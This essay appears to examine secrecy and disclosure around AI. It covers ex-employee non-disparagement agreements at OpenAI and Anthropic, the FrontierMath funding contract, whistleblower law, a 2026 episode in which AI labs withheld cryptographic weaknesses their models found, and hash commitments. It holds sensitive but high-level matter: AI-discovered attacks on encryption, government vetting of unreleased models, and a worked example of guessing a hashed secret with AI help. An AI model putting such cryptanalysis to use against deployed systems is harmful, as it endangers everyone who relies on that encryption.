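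Barnes thought confidentiality mattered more than the ban on criticism, because most useful criticism relies on things a person saw at work. She also said that companies can punish critics informally, for example by becoming less willing to collaborate, and that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. As far as she could remember, fear of losing money had never influenced her decisions. She had assumed that the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, but she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

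### From warrant canaries to a list of names

The US government can order a communications company to hand over customers' data and forbid it to tell anyone about the order. Some internet companies therefore published a sentence saying they had never received such an order. If one arrived, the company could delete the sentence, and attentive readers would notice the change even though the company had not mentioned the order. The sentence is known as a warrant canary, after the canaries that coal miners took underground because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people.

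The usual legal argument for warrant canaries is that the US government has much less power to make people say something false than to stop them from speaking. A company that keeps a canary up after receiving an order would be lying, and the government probably can't force it to lie. Other countries can prohibit canaries. Australia, for example, has made it illegal in some cases to disclose either that an order exists or that it doesn't.

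At the end of May 2024, two weeks after Piper's first article, the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* adapted the idea to private contracts. It listed former OpenAI staff and invited anyone not under the agreement to say so in a comment or an email, so that their entry could be updated. Unlike a company with a warrant canary, these former employees had made no earlier statement that they could withdraw, so the method relied on replies from people not bound by the agreement to make the others' silence more noticeable.

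The authors estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. They counted seven people in total, including Kokotajlo, who had said they weren't subject to the terms.

With so few replies, a missing one was weak evidence that someone was still under the agreement. Suppose 10% of the people on the list were still under it and none of them could reply. If only 2% of the others replied, the chance that a given silent person was still under the agreement would be 10.2%, barely above the original 10%. If 80% of the others had replied, the chance would have risen to 36%, which still means that most of the silent people would have been free to reply.

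The list worked better for people in prominent jobs. The authors were most worried about former employees who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise on policy, since it is hard to trust someone's judgement of a company she has promised never to criticise. Four of the people they had named in this group replied, and the authors took them off that part of the list. Barnes had recently been released from the agreement, and the other three said they had never signed one, so the authors' suspicion of those three was reasonable but wrong. Five other names remained. The four replies don't tell us much about these five, because people with a simple answer are the most likely to give one.

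Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements, thought there were ordinary reasons for not answering. Some people wanted time to decide what to say, some feared other forms of retaliation, and most didn't want to associate themselves publicly with a controversy. He added that people in policy jobs seldom criticise individual companies anyway, because they want to appear impartial. Another commenter replied that this made an undisclosed promise worse, because if an official does have to criticise a company, the public should know whether she has a personal reason to hold back.

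Hilton was right that silence was weak evidence about any individual. But knowing that an evaluator is probably free to speak isn't enough for the public to trust her, and someone in that job could have settled the question in one sentence.

Companies could also weaken future canaries. A private contract can require people to say things, so a lawyer who knew about the list could try to draft an agreement requiring staff to deny having signed one. A court might refuse to enforce it, but few former employees would want to pay for the test case.

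### Letting staff contradict the company

Barnes also recommended an idea that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed in 2018. An organisation would underline the statements it wanted outsiders to rely on. Its employees could then anonymously attach caveats or contradictions, which the public would see next to each statement.

For example, a company might underline a promise to pause development of a model that reached a certain level of ability until a certain safeguard was in place. Barnes thought the method would suit such promises especially well. An employee who knew that managers planned to make an exception could add "This doesn't apply to internal use" without publishing an exposé or resigning.

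Under this proposal, staff could easily object to a false statement, so their silence would be evidence that it is true. That evidence would be stronger if more people knew the truth. If 50 employees know that a statement is false and each has a 10% chance of saying so, the chance that at least one will is 99.5%. If only three people know, the chance is 27%, and the company could probably guess who wrote the caveat. The proposal would work best for matters that are widely known inside an organisation. The company would also have to waive confidentiality for the caveats and tolerate some that are mistaken or spiteful. A company with something to hide would underline nothing, but outsiders could notice that.

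### Anthropic's concealed terms

Around the start of July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had used similar agreements. He said he was confident of this because of private information he couldn't share. He said Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant amount of money to promise never to disparage the company or reveal the promise. He knew of no case in which it had threatened equity someone had already earned.

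Readers couldn't examine his evidence, so at first they had to rely on his reputation. But his claim was specific, and both Anthropic and the people who had signed the agreements knew the terms and could confirm or deny it.

McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity. He said it had routinely included non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June because it had decided they conflicted with its mission. He said anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

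Habryka objected that the agreements he knew about weren't unclear, since they explicitly banned any mention of the non-disparagement terms. Nanda, a former employee, supported him in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, confirming that when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, he signed an agreement that required him to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. McCandlish then clarified that he was only saying everyone could now talk about such agreements, not denying that Anthropic had offered them. The company would still honour its obligations under mutual agreements.

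Nanda's terms were milder than OpenAI's. He had received a cash payment and was not threatened with losing something he had already earned. The ban on disparagement applied to both sides, with exceptions for whistleblowing under British law and for reporting crimes. Anthropic had also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, and it agreed to lift the restrictions when he asked.

Once Nanda was free to speak, he had little to complain about. He was broadly a fan of Anthropic, though he was concerned about its willingness to advance the most powerful AI. A secret gag agreement therefore doesn't show that the person bound by it has anything damaging to say. But before July 2024, Nanda's silence wasn't evidence that he thought well of the company either, and a well-informed reader should have discounted any praise he gave it.

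The episode also suggests that a claim based on undisclosed evidence deserves attention when others could publicly contradict it. Anthropic could have denied Habryka's claim outright, and former employees could have backed up the denial. Someone who says "I have an important result but can't discuss it" takes no such risk.

### The FrontierMath contract

Organisations can sign restrictive agreements too. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on it. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper, though earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI.

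A contractor for Epoch using the name Meemi drew attention to this the following month in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to prevent leaks, such as not discussing problems by email. Many assumed that nobody outside Epoch would see the questions and answers. Epoch had told some of them, but not systematically, that an AI company was paying, and it hadn't named the company. According to AiNews, Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors told her they hadn't known about OpenAI's special access and would have reconsidered taking part if they had.

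Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing either who funded the work or that OpenAI could see much of the data. He wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder and made openness with contributors a condition of the deal.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3. However, the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

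The contract therefore explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but not why so many mathematicians didn't know any AI company was involved. When an organisation says it wasn't allowed to speak, outsiders should ask exactly what it wasn't allowed to say, because it may have withheld more than its contract required.

The secrecy also affected how people understood o3's score. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it, for example by testing many experimental models and developing the ones that do best. One critic urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems answered that even a written promise would be hard to check. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model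 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen, which Epoch was still preparing.

If Epoch had disclosed the arrangement in November, mathematicians could have decided whether to keep contributing, and readers could have judged the December score more cautiously from the start. Epoch promised that in future it would tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and would publish the same information. A commenter suggested that Epoch also invite standing questions, such as whether it had any undisclosed funder, and answer yes, no or "can't reply". That would help only if Epoch accepted no secret funders, or sometimes declined to answer when it had none.

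### Why companies want these terms

Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. Shen (2024), an employment lawyer, noted in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that non-disparagement clauses had been standard in separation agreements for years. Shen opposes them because they can protect managers who behave badly. But a company that has dismissed someone often can't answer that person's public complaints without exposing private details about other staff or inviting a lawsuit. It may reasonably offer extra money in exchange for silence, which the employee can refuse.

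A company may also want to hide how much it paid, so that the next person to leave doesn't demand the same. A company that commissions a difficult test may not want competitors to know which abilities it is working on.

These reasons do much less to justify hiding the restriction itself. A former employee could say "I've agreed not to criticise the company" without revealing the payment or anything about her colleagues. The company would mainly lose the appearance that she has no criticisms, which it has no right to. These reasons also don't justify OpenAI's threat to take back equity that people had already earned, which a California employment lawyer described to Vox as "egregious and unusual".

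### The law in late 2026

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible breach of securities law to the agency. According to the complaint, OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal regulators and to give up government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. The SEC investigates in private, so the public may never learn the outcome of a complaint unless the agency brings a case.

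California went further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars developers of the most powerful AI models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. A catastrophic danger is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. But the whistleblower rules only protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem might not qualify.

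In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would apply nationally. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a press release about a letter from 22 groups backing the bill, cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive exit and confidentiality agreements as a reason for it. The bill would protect contractors and current and former employees who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and that a worker whose employer retaliated could get the job back and receive double the lost pay.

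The bill had not become law by November 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bills the old Congress hasn't passed lapse then, so supporters would have to reintroduce this one, although the Democrats among its sponsors may make that easier.

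A separate effort in the House could strengthen whistleblower protection or weaken it. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* described a June 2026 draft that would protect whistleblowers but also override, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models. The draft was later split up, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the pieces had reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena also reported that the package would bring California's frontier safety law, SB 53, under federal control. If that included the law's whistleblower rules, staff in California could lose their existing protection unless Congress replaced it.

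These measures mainly help people who want to report a danger or a violation to someone in authority, and do much less for someone who wants to tell the public that a company does poor work. Suppose Ines, the researcher in the earlier example, had left a large AI company convinced that it exaggerated its safety research. She might be able to warn an official about a specific hazard, but a blog post calling the research shoddy could still break her exit agreement. If she stayed silent and the agreement were secret as well, outsiders would probably assume she had no complaints.

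## The undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A government can keep researchers quiet by asking, and the public may not learn about the request until much later. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that US officials and the leading AI companies began private talks about encryption in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

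The discovery was a deep secret for months. It became a shallow one in late November, when outsiders heard that OpenAI and Anthropic had found something. The companies confirmed this on 5 December, but by the next day nobody with direct knowledge had said publicly which encryption was weak.

### Aaronson's posts and the rumours about RSA

On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, commented on his blog that he had heard a great many rumours that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a fast way to factor large numbers. Someone with such a method could read messages encrypted with RSA, which relies on factoring being slow. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time.

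The next day he wrote that several reliable sources had made him virtually certain the labs were withholding one or more cryptographic "bombshells", and that some of the new algorithms would break encryption now in use. He also wrote that he was much less confident about what the findings were, and that the story might have changed as people passed it along. On 27 November, in a joking post about a phone call from a financial journalist, he added that he had specific information about a coming theoretical advance that wouldn't endanger working systems.

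Aaronson was therefore nearly sure that the labs had something, was well informed about one harmless result, and was repeating hearsay about factoring. He added a note that what he was nearly sure they had fell far short of a fast factoring method. Many readers still treated these claims as one. Infobae reported that he later complained about posts on X that exaggerated what he had said, and told people worried about their bitcoin to look for rumours elsewhere. In hindsight, thezvi thought much of the early talk looked like a misreading of Aaronson.

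His caveats were clear, but the word "bombshells" suggested that the findings were very important, which he couldn't know without the details. Still, he was right that the labs were withholding something, and he said so a week before any government did.

CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* reported that at least three rumours were going around by 26 November. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, had heard all of them.

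| Rumoured breakthrough | What the public had learned by 6 December |
|---|---|
| Fast factoring, which would break RSA | Google had published a factoring method with no practical use against encryption |
| An attack on elliptic curves | People repeated second-hand reports of a serious weakening, but the companies named no algorithm |
| An attack on Ring-LWE, a lattice problem behind some newer encryption | Anthropic had published an attack that works only in theory |

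On 28 November the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had seen no specific, actionable information about an immediate practical threat, and that public information didn't support the rumours about factoring. This was a fair summary of the public evidence, but Coinbase could have written the same thing if a lab had broken RSA and told only the government, so the statement couldn't reassure anyone who suspected a secret.

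### The review group and the lattice papers

Early on Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, a software engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, and some readers took it as a hint that Anthropic was about to announce a major finding, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Weis replied that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant the post as an announcement. He didn't rule one out, and Anthropic made an announcement the following evening.

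The group consists of 21 researchers from universities and industry, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, who take part in a personal capacity. They advise on how to disclose a cryptographic break, tell the people it affects and prepare for the next one. The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* noted that, at the launch, the website didn't explain how the group would choose incidents to review, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority.

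Anthropic released its four lattice papers on 30 November. The title of the most important one was already public, because a briefed outsider had posted a scrambled version of it, which someone unscrambled. The paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the US government's post-quantum standards. In theory the algorithm is faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

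An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the old attack on a key of size n takes 2^(0.3n) steps and the new one takes n^((log₂ n)²). For a key of size 512, the old attack needs about 2^154 steps and the new one 2^729, so the new one is far slower. For a key of size 8,192, the old attack needs about 2^2458 steps and the new one 2^2197, so the new one is faster, though neither would ever finish.

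Aaronson (2026) discussed the result in *Now It Can Be Told*, shortly before the papers came out. He expected the algorithm to be impractical but concluded that some of the main "post-quantum" methods weren't post-quantum. Anthropic was less pessimistic and still considered the two standards among the strongest available, although it now had less long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose regular patterns keep keys small. Its other three papers had made it more confident in unstructured lattices.

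The review group had seen drafts and judged that the attack fell far short of compromising the current standards. It advised everyone to keep switching to them, because waiting would mean relying for longer on older methods, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. It also suggested using the highest security level an application can support, and combining methods based on different mathematics so that one failure doesn't expose everything.

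This was useful advice, but some people had already drawn conclusions. Before the full papers were out, the cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter predicted that developers would abandon lattices for signatures based on hash functions, which are much larger and more awkward to use. Neither Anthropic nor the review group recommended that switch.

Elliot Glazer, the mathematician who blamed the weeks of secrecy for needless panic, argued that a result like this hadn't needed "responsible disclosure". He was probably right that publishing it earlier would have hurt nobody, but Anthropic had to establish that first, and checking can be slow. In July the company had published improved attacks on HAWK, an experimental signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Claude found the attack on the cipher in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become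 confident it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

Some of the delay before 30 November may have been spent on similar checks. Even so, Anthropic could have said, as soon as the rumours started, that outside cryptographers were reviewing a theoretical result and that nobody needed to do anything yet. Aaronson's post of 27 November was the closest the public got to such a statement.

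### The warnings of 2 December

Two days after the papers appeared, the NSA published an advisory saying that recent discoveries by AI companies, along with existing worries about quantum computers, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use. Neither document named a weak algorithm.

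The two statements sound contradictory but can both be true. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a file must stay secret for ten years and an attack becomes practical in five, a spy who copies the file today will be able to read it while it still needs to be secret, even though nobody can read it now. The joint statement also denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so an immediate but narrow threat remained possible.

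In its guidance, the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove many encryption methods that it doesn't approve for those networks, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Sen pointed out in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that the guidance didn't mention anyone having weakened these methods. The NSA also allowed larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet. An outsider could take this as a mild sign that the NSA didn't think large RSA keys were about to fail.

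A US official said the warning concerned a discovery separate from the lattice papers but wouldn't say which companies had made it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Many people had assumed the warning was about those papers. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography developer, said this kind of statement from the NSA was "not business as usual".

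That evening eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the three AI developers, issued a two-sentence statement supporting the government's advice. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, another of the eight, used much stronger language. After his briefing he told people not to ignore or underestimate the matter, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

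Britain's cyber agency then gave the government's claim some support. Its technical director, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid and that there was no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The most informative part of his statement was that the discovery was valid, because this meant officials hadn't overreacted to a mistaken proof. The two countries' agencies work closely together, so his statement wasn't an entirely independent check, but he was risking his own agency's reputation by making it.

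### The NSA's request

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to route any further work through a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA had made this request weeks earlier, before the rumours started. As of 4 December neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

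OpenAI and Anthropic answered indirectly in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they tested their models' cryptographic abilities because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. But they didn't say whether anyone had asked them to stop or whether they had stopped, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether they paused the research or refused to.

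A temporary pause could be sensible if the labs' security is poor, because a thief can't steal a method that nobody has developed. It would be harder to justify if rivals were close to the same discovery, since defenders would lose their advance warning. Outsiders can't judge which applies without knowing how hard the discovery was, and the companies have withheld even the exact dates.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes and could exploit a weakness that few others know about. But the public warning counts against this explanation for the secrecy, since everyone who follows the NSA's advice becomes harder to spy on. A reader who remembers Dual_EC_DRBG might suspect that the agency has a way into the replacements too, but no evidence of that has come out.

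According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime and said it was unclear why the government hides it, but he praised the encryption effort as smart and proactive. The officials may well be making good decisions, but Dennis Thompson's test for democratic secrecy is whether citizens can debate the policy, and they could not debate this one until journalists reported it.

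### Whether to name the weak algorithm

The main argument for secrecy is that naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look. Suppose an attacker knows that one of three algorithms is weak and needs a year to study each. She would take two years on average to find the weakness if she tried them in random order, but only one year if the companies named the weak algorithm.

But the same information helps defenders. Suppose a company uses all three methods in different systems and needs a year to replace each. It would replace the weak one after two years on average if it didn't know which one that was, and could replace it after one year if it did. In this example, naming the weak method saves attackers and defenders the same amount of time.

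The better argument for silence is that most defenders can act without knowing which methods are weak. The NSA wants them to replace RSA and elliptic curves anyway, because quantum computers threaten both, and the companies said that the new standards don't share the weaknesses. A bank can therefore start switching, though it would still like to know what to replace first, and some organisations face a harder choice.

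Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, is one of them. Its validators, the computers that agree on new transactions, sign their votes using an elliptic curve. On 6 December its co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote that this curve was "no longer comfortably safe", according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin says cryptography behind Ethereum's validators is 'no longer comfortably safe'* (2026). No one with direct knowledge had spoken publicly, so he relied on "whisper networks", which he said had been right before and pointed strongly to elliptic curves.

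Buterin said that he disliked acting on rumours and wanted the labs to disclose "the target and severity of the currently known attacks". He argued that until Ethereum replaces its elliptic curves, its security depends on trusting the labs and the people passing on the rumours not to hide attacks. Ian Miers, a cryptographer at the University of Maryland, said Buterin's account matched what he was hearing, but that his own information was third-hand. If both men's information came from the same few insiders, Miers's agreement adds little evidence for Buterin's account.

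Ethlabs, a group of Ethereum researchers, has already acted on the rumours. It withdrew an anti-censorship feature from a planned upgrade so that people could work on the new threats instead. Julian Ma had worked on the feature for a year. If the rumours about elliptic curves turn out to be false, Ethereum will have lost that feature for a while in return for a change it would eventually have needed anyway because of quantum computers.

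Another clue came on 3 December, when Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Google had signed the industry statement and was reportedly among the companies that had briefed the NSA. Its decision could have been an ordinary precaution against quantum computers, but an attacker would surely have noticed the timing. The companies also ruled out the post-quantum standards, which left RSA and elliptic curves as the obvious candidates. By 6 December a capable attacker could therefore make a good guess at the target, although defenders still had nothing official to cite.

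People can know that elliptic curves are weak without knowing how to attack them, and the companies have good reason to withhold the method for as long as possible. They may not be able to withhold it for long. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, expects freely available AI models to find the same results within months and has told teams to prepare for leaks within weeks.

### Panic, and no way to check

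Bitcoin fell by around 12% on 3 December, the day after the warnings. By Saturday afternoon it was trading at about $43,560, after briefly falling to $41,000, according to The Block's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography* (2026). Binji Pande of Ethlabs summed up the official message as "we know something, it's bad, we can't tell you". In The Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026), he said people in that position should either say nothing or take proper steps towards disclosure.

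Some of the loss was probably needless. The Block attributed much of the panic to the lattice papers, which cryptographers said didn't affect Bitcoin. But Bitcoin does rely on elliptic curves, one of the rumoured targets. If those curves are weaker than believed, the coins are riskier to own and a lower price is reasonable. A fuller announcement would have caused that drop too. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the loss came from misplaced panic and how much from this risk.

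Saying nothing would also have done harm. Adversaries will still have the data they collect this year when an attack becomes practical, so each month of delay exposes more data. The companies moved their own switch to post-quantum encryption forward by several years, and other organisations needed a reason to do the same.

The public also can't check the claim that the weakness is real but not urgent. It has to trust the companies, two governments and a few briefed executives, all of whom had reasons to prefer this message. It makes the companies look powerful and responsible, and it helps the governments avoid a run on the banks. Lawmakers have requested a classified briefing, where a few of them could ask questions but couldn't repeat the answers to voters.

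Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of the review group, had proposed a partial remedy on 20 November, a few days before Aaronson's posts. He asked AI labs to let academic cryptographers use their strongest models and to report the attacks that failed as well as those that succeeded. Without such reports, he argued, people may abandon sound encryption.

A failed attack can be quite informative. Suppose cryptographers think there is a 20% chance that a method has a serious flaw, and that a determined effort by the best model would find the flaw 70% of the time if it existed. If a lab makes that effort and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 7%. If the lab doesn't report the failure, everyone else's estimate stays at 20%, or rises after they hear a rumour.

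The review group made a similar request, and Anthropic partly met it on 30 November by reporting that it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice encryption. But once a lab has found a weakness, reporting its failures elsewhere can reveal where the weakness is. If it lists ten methods and reports failed attacks on nine of them, outsiders will look at the tenth. A lab would have to start publishing such reports regularly before it finds anything, and leave some sound methods out of each one. Otherwise an omission would be as revealing as the missing papers on fission were to Flyorov.

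### Which partial disclosures helped

The most useful statements in the episode were about what was unaffected. On 5 December the companies said that their findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and didn't affect the post-quantum standards. Before that, a worried engineer might have put off switching to those standards, the opposite of what the NSA wanted. An official had said on 2 December that the two discoveries were separate, but anonymously, so many people either missed the distinction or didn't believe it.

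The companies could have said this on 2 December without telling attackers much, since the government was already recommending the new standards. The delay may have been an accident, because VandeHei reported that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

Practical instructions also worked reasonably well. River, a bitcoin company, said it was moving about 32,231 bitcoin, then worth roughly $1.4 billion, away from an address whose public key was visible. An attacker who can break elliptic curves starts from the public key, so coins are much harder to steal if nobody has seen their public key. River didn't need to know what the labs had found to take this precaution.

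The instructions did mislead people about the cause, though. Because the remedy was "post-quantum" encryption, many assumed that the danger came from quantum computers. When Binance moved its own coins, it assured customers that there was no public evidence of a quantum computer breaking Bitcoin's signatures. That was true, but the reports that worried Buterin were about attacks that run on ordinary computers. One sentence saying which kind of computer an attacker needs would have cleared this up, but it would also have revealed a little more about the method.

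The statements that fed rumours most, such as Aaronson's "bombshells" and Prince's warning, gave people reason to worry but set no limit on how bad the problem might be, so people guessed. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli joked that there was a proof of P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently do anything quantum computers can, including breaking RSA. Mark Chen of OpenAI had to deny it outright. The denial stopped one false story, but when a company denies some rumours, its silence about others looks more suspicious. A Glomar response has the same problem if people use it only when they have something to hide.

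The Ethereum Foundation was much more specific on 6 December, when it warned that an elliptic curve called BN254 was no longer secure against existing computers. Tornado Cash, a service that hides who is sending cryptocurrency to whom, relies on this curve and held about $444 million. The foundation told Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money calmly over the coming weeks, and said that the Ethereum blockchain itself and typical wallets didn't use the curve, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026). It didn't say who had discovered the weakness or how an attack would work, although Pande had claimed two days earlier that everything in Ethereum happens very publicly.

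Users withdrew about $7.4 million from the two largest pools in the first three hours, less than 2% of the total, and Ethereum's own currency was up 10% on the day. That doesn't look like a panic, though one morning of trading is weak evidence. The warning might also have been too strong. Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack in bits, and each lost bit halves the work. Buterin put BN254 at about 78 bits before any new discovery, which is roughly a quadrillion times less work than the usual target of 128, and guessed that it might now be near 60. Guillemet objected that the 78 figure seemed to come from unreviewed estimates, and that such an attack would need an enormous amount of memory. Another cryptographer, Ariel Gabizon, didn't see why the new weakness should add to the old one.

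They could have this argument because the foundation had named the curve, BN254. Naming it also showed thieves where to look, but waiting for a repair would have protected nobody, because BN254 is permanently built into Tornado Cash's code. Users could withdraw each deposit with a single transaction.

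## Proving a claim without revealing it

Outsiders could not check most of the claims about broken encryption in late 2026. Cryptographers have two tools that sometimes let outsiders check a claim without learning the secret. A hash commitment lets a researcher prove later that she had a particular text on a certain date. A zero-knowledge proof lets her prove now that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

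### Hash commitments

A hash function turns any text into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. One common function, SHA3-256, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the fingerprint except by guessing.

Suppose Ines, the researcher in the earlier example who can train AI models for a tenth of the usual cost, wants to be able to prove one day that she had the method in March. She writes it up as a text m, picks a long random string r, and publishes

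c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function. She keeps r and m to herself. Years later she publishes both, and anyone can run the function and check that it gives c.

She can't later substitute a different text, because she would need two texts with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair for SHA3-256 should take about 2^128 attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts per second would need around ten trillion years.

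The random string r keeps the text hidden. Without it, anyone who suspects what the text says can hash their guess and compare the result with the published hash. If Ines had committed to just the word "yes" or "no", a stranger would need at most two attempts. If r is 128 random bits, a stranger who guesses the text correctly can't confirm it, because they would also have to guess r. This works only while r stays secret.

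### The title that lasted less than a day

On Sunday 29 November 2026, Charles Hoskinson, founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted the hash of a paper's title. Anthropic had briefed him on its upcoming work on lattice cryptography, and he wanted to prove later that he had known about it. But he left out the random string, and according to thezvi, the title was public by 7:10 the next morning.

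According to Aaronson, security researcher Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to try plausible titles until one matched. The Block repeated the calculation for its article *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) and got the same fingerprint, although it credited the hash to Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer who had seen the research.

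The 16-word title was easier to guess than its length implies, because people in the field write titles in a predictable way and rumours had already suggested the subject. If a title has six parts and an AI model suggests 20 phrases for each, there are 64 million possible titles, which a laptop checking a million a second could test in about a minute. If Hoskinson had added 128 random bits, DeBono could not have confirmed a guess even if it was right.

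DeBono needed the exact title. An Anthropic employee had shared a draft with cryptographers two weeks earlier. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic on AI* gives the draft's title, which began with the word "Galactic" and lacked some technical words at the end. (Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it becomes faster only for inputs too large for anyone to use.) Anyone who hashed the draft title would have got a completely different fingerprint, with no hint that they were close.

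The leak did little harm because Anthropic released the papers that evening. It could have been much worse if the short text had named a weak algorithm. Only a few dozen algorithms are widely used, so anybody could test them all by hand.

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed a way to test AI models for dangerous knowledge, such as facts useful for bioterrorism, without publishing the answers. Experts would publish each question with a hash of its answer, and a developer could hash a model's answer to see whether it matched. The method can't use a secret random string to prevent this kind of guessing, because developers must be able to check answers themselves. Bricman instead suggested a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess.

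The slow function offers only limited protection. If the answer is one of 100,000 known chemicals, a single processor core would need up to 69 days to try them all, but a hundred cores would finish within 17 hours. Bricman also pointed out that a language model could put the most likely answers first, and admitted that the slow function was the main protection against this.

### Committing to flaws that nobody has fixed

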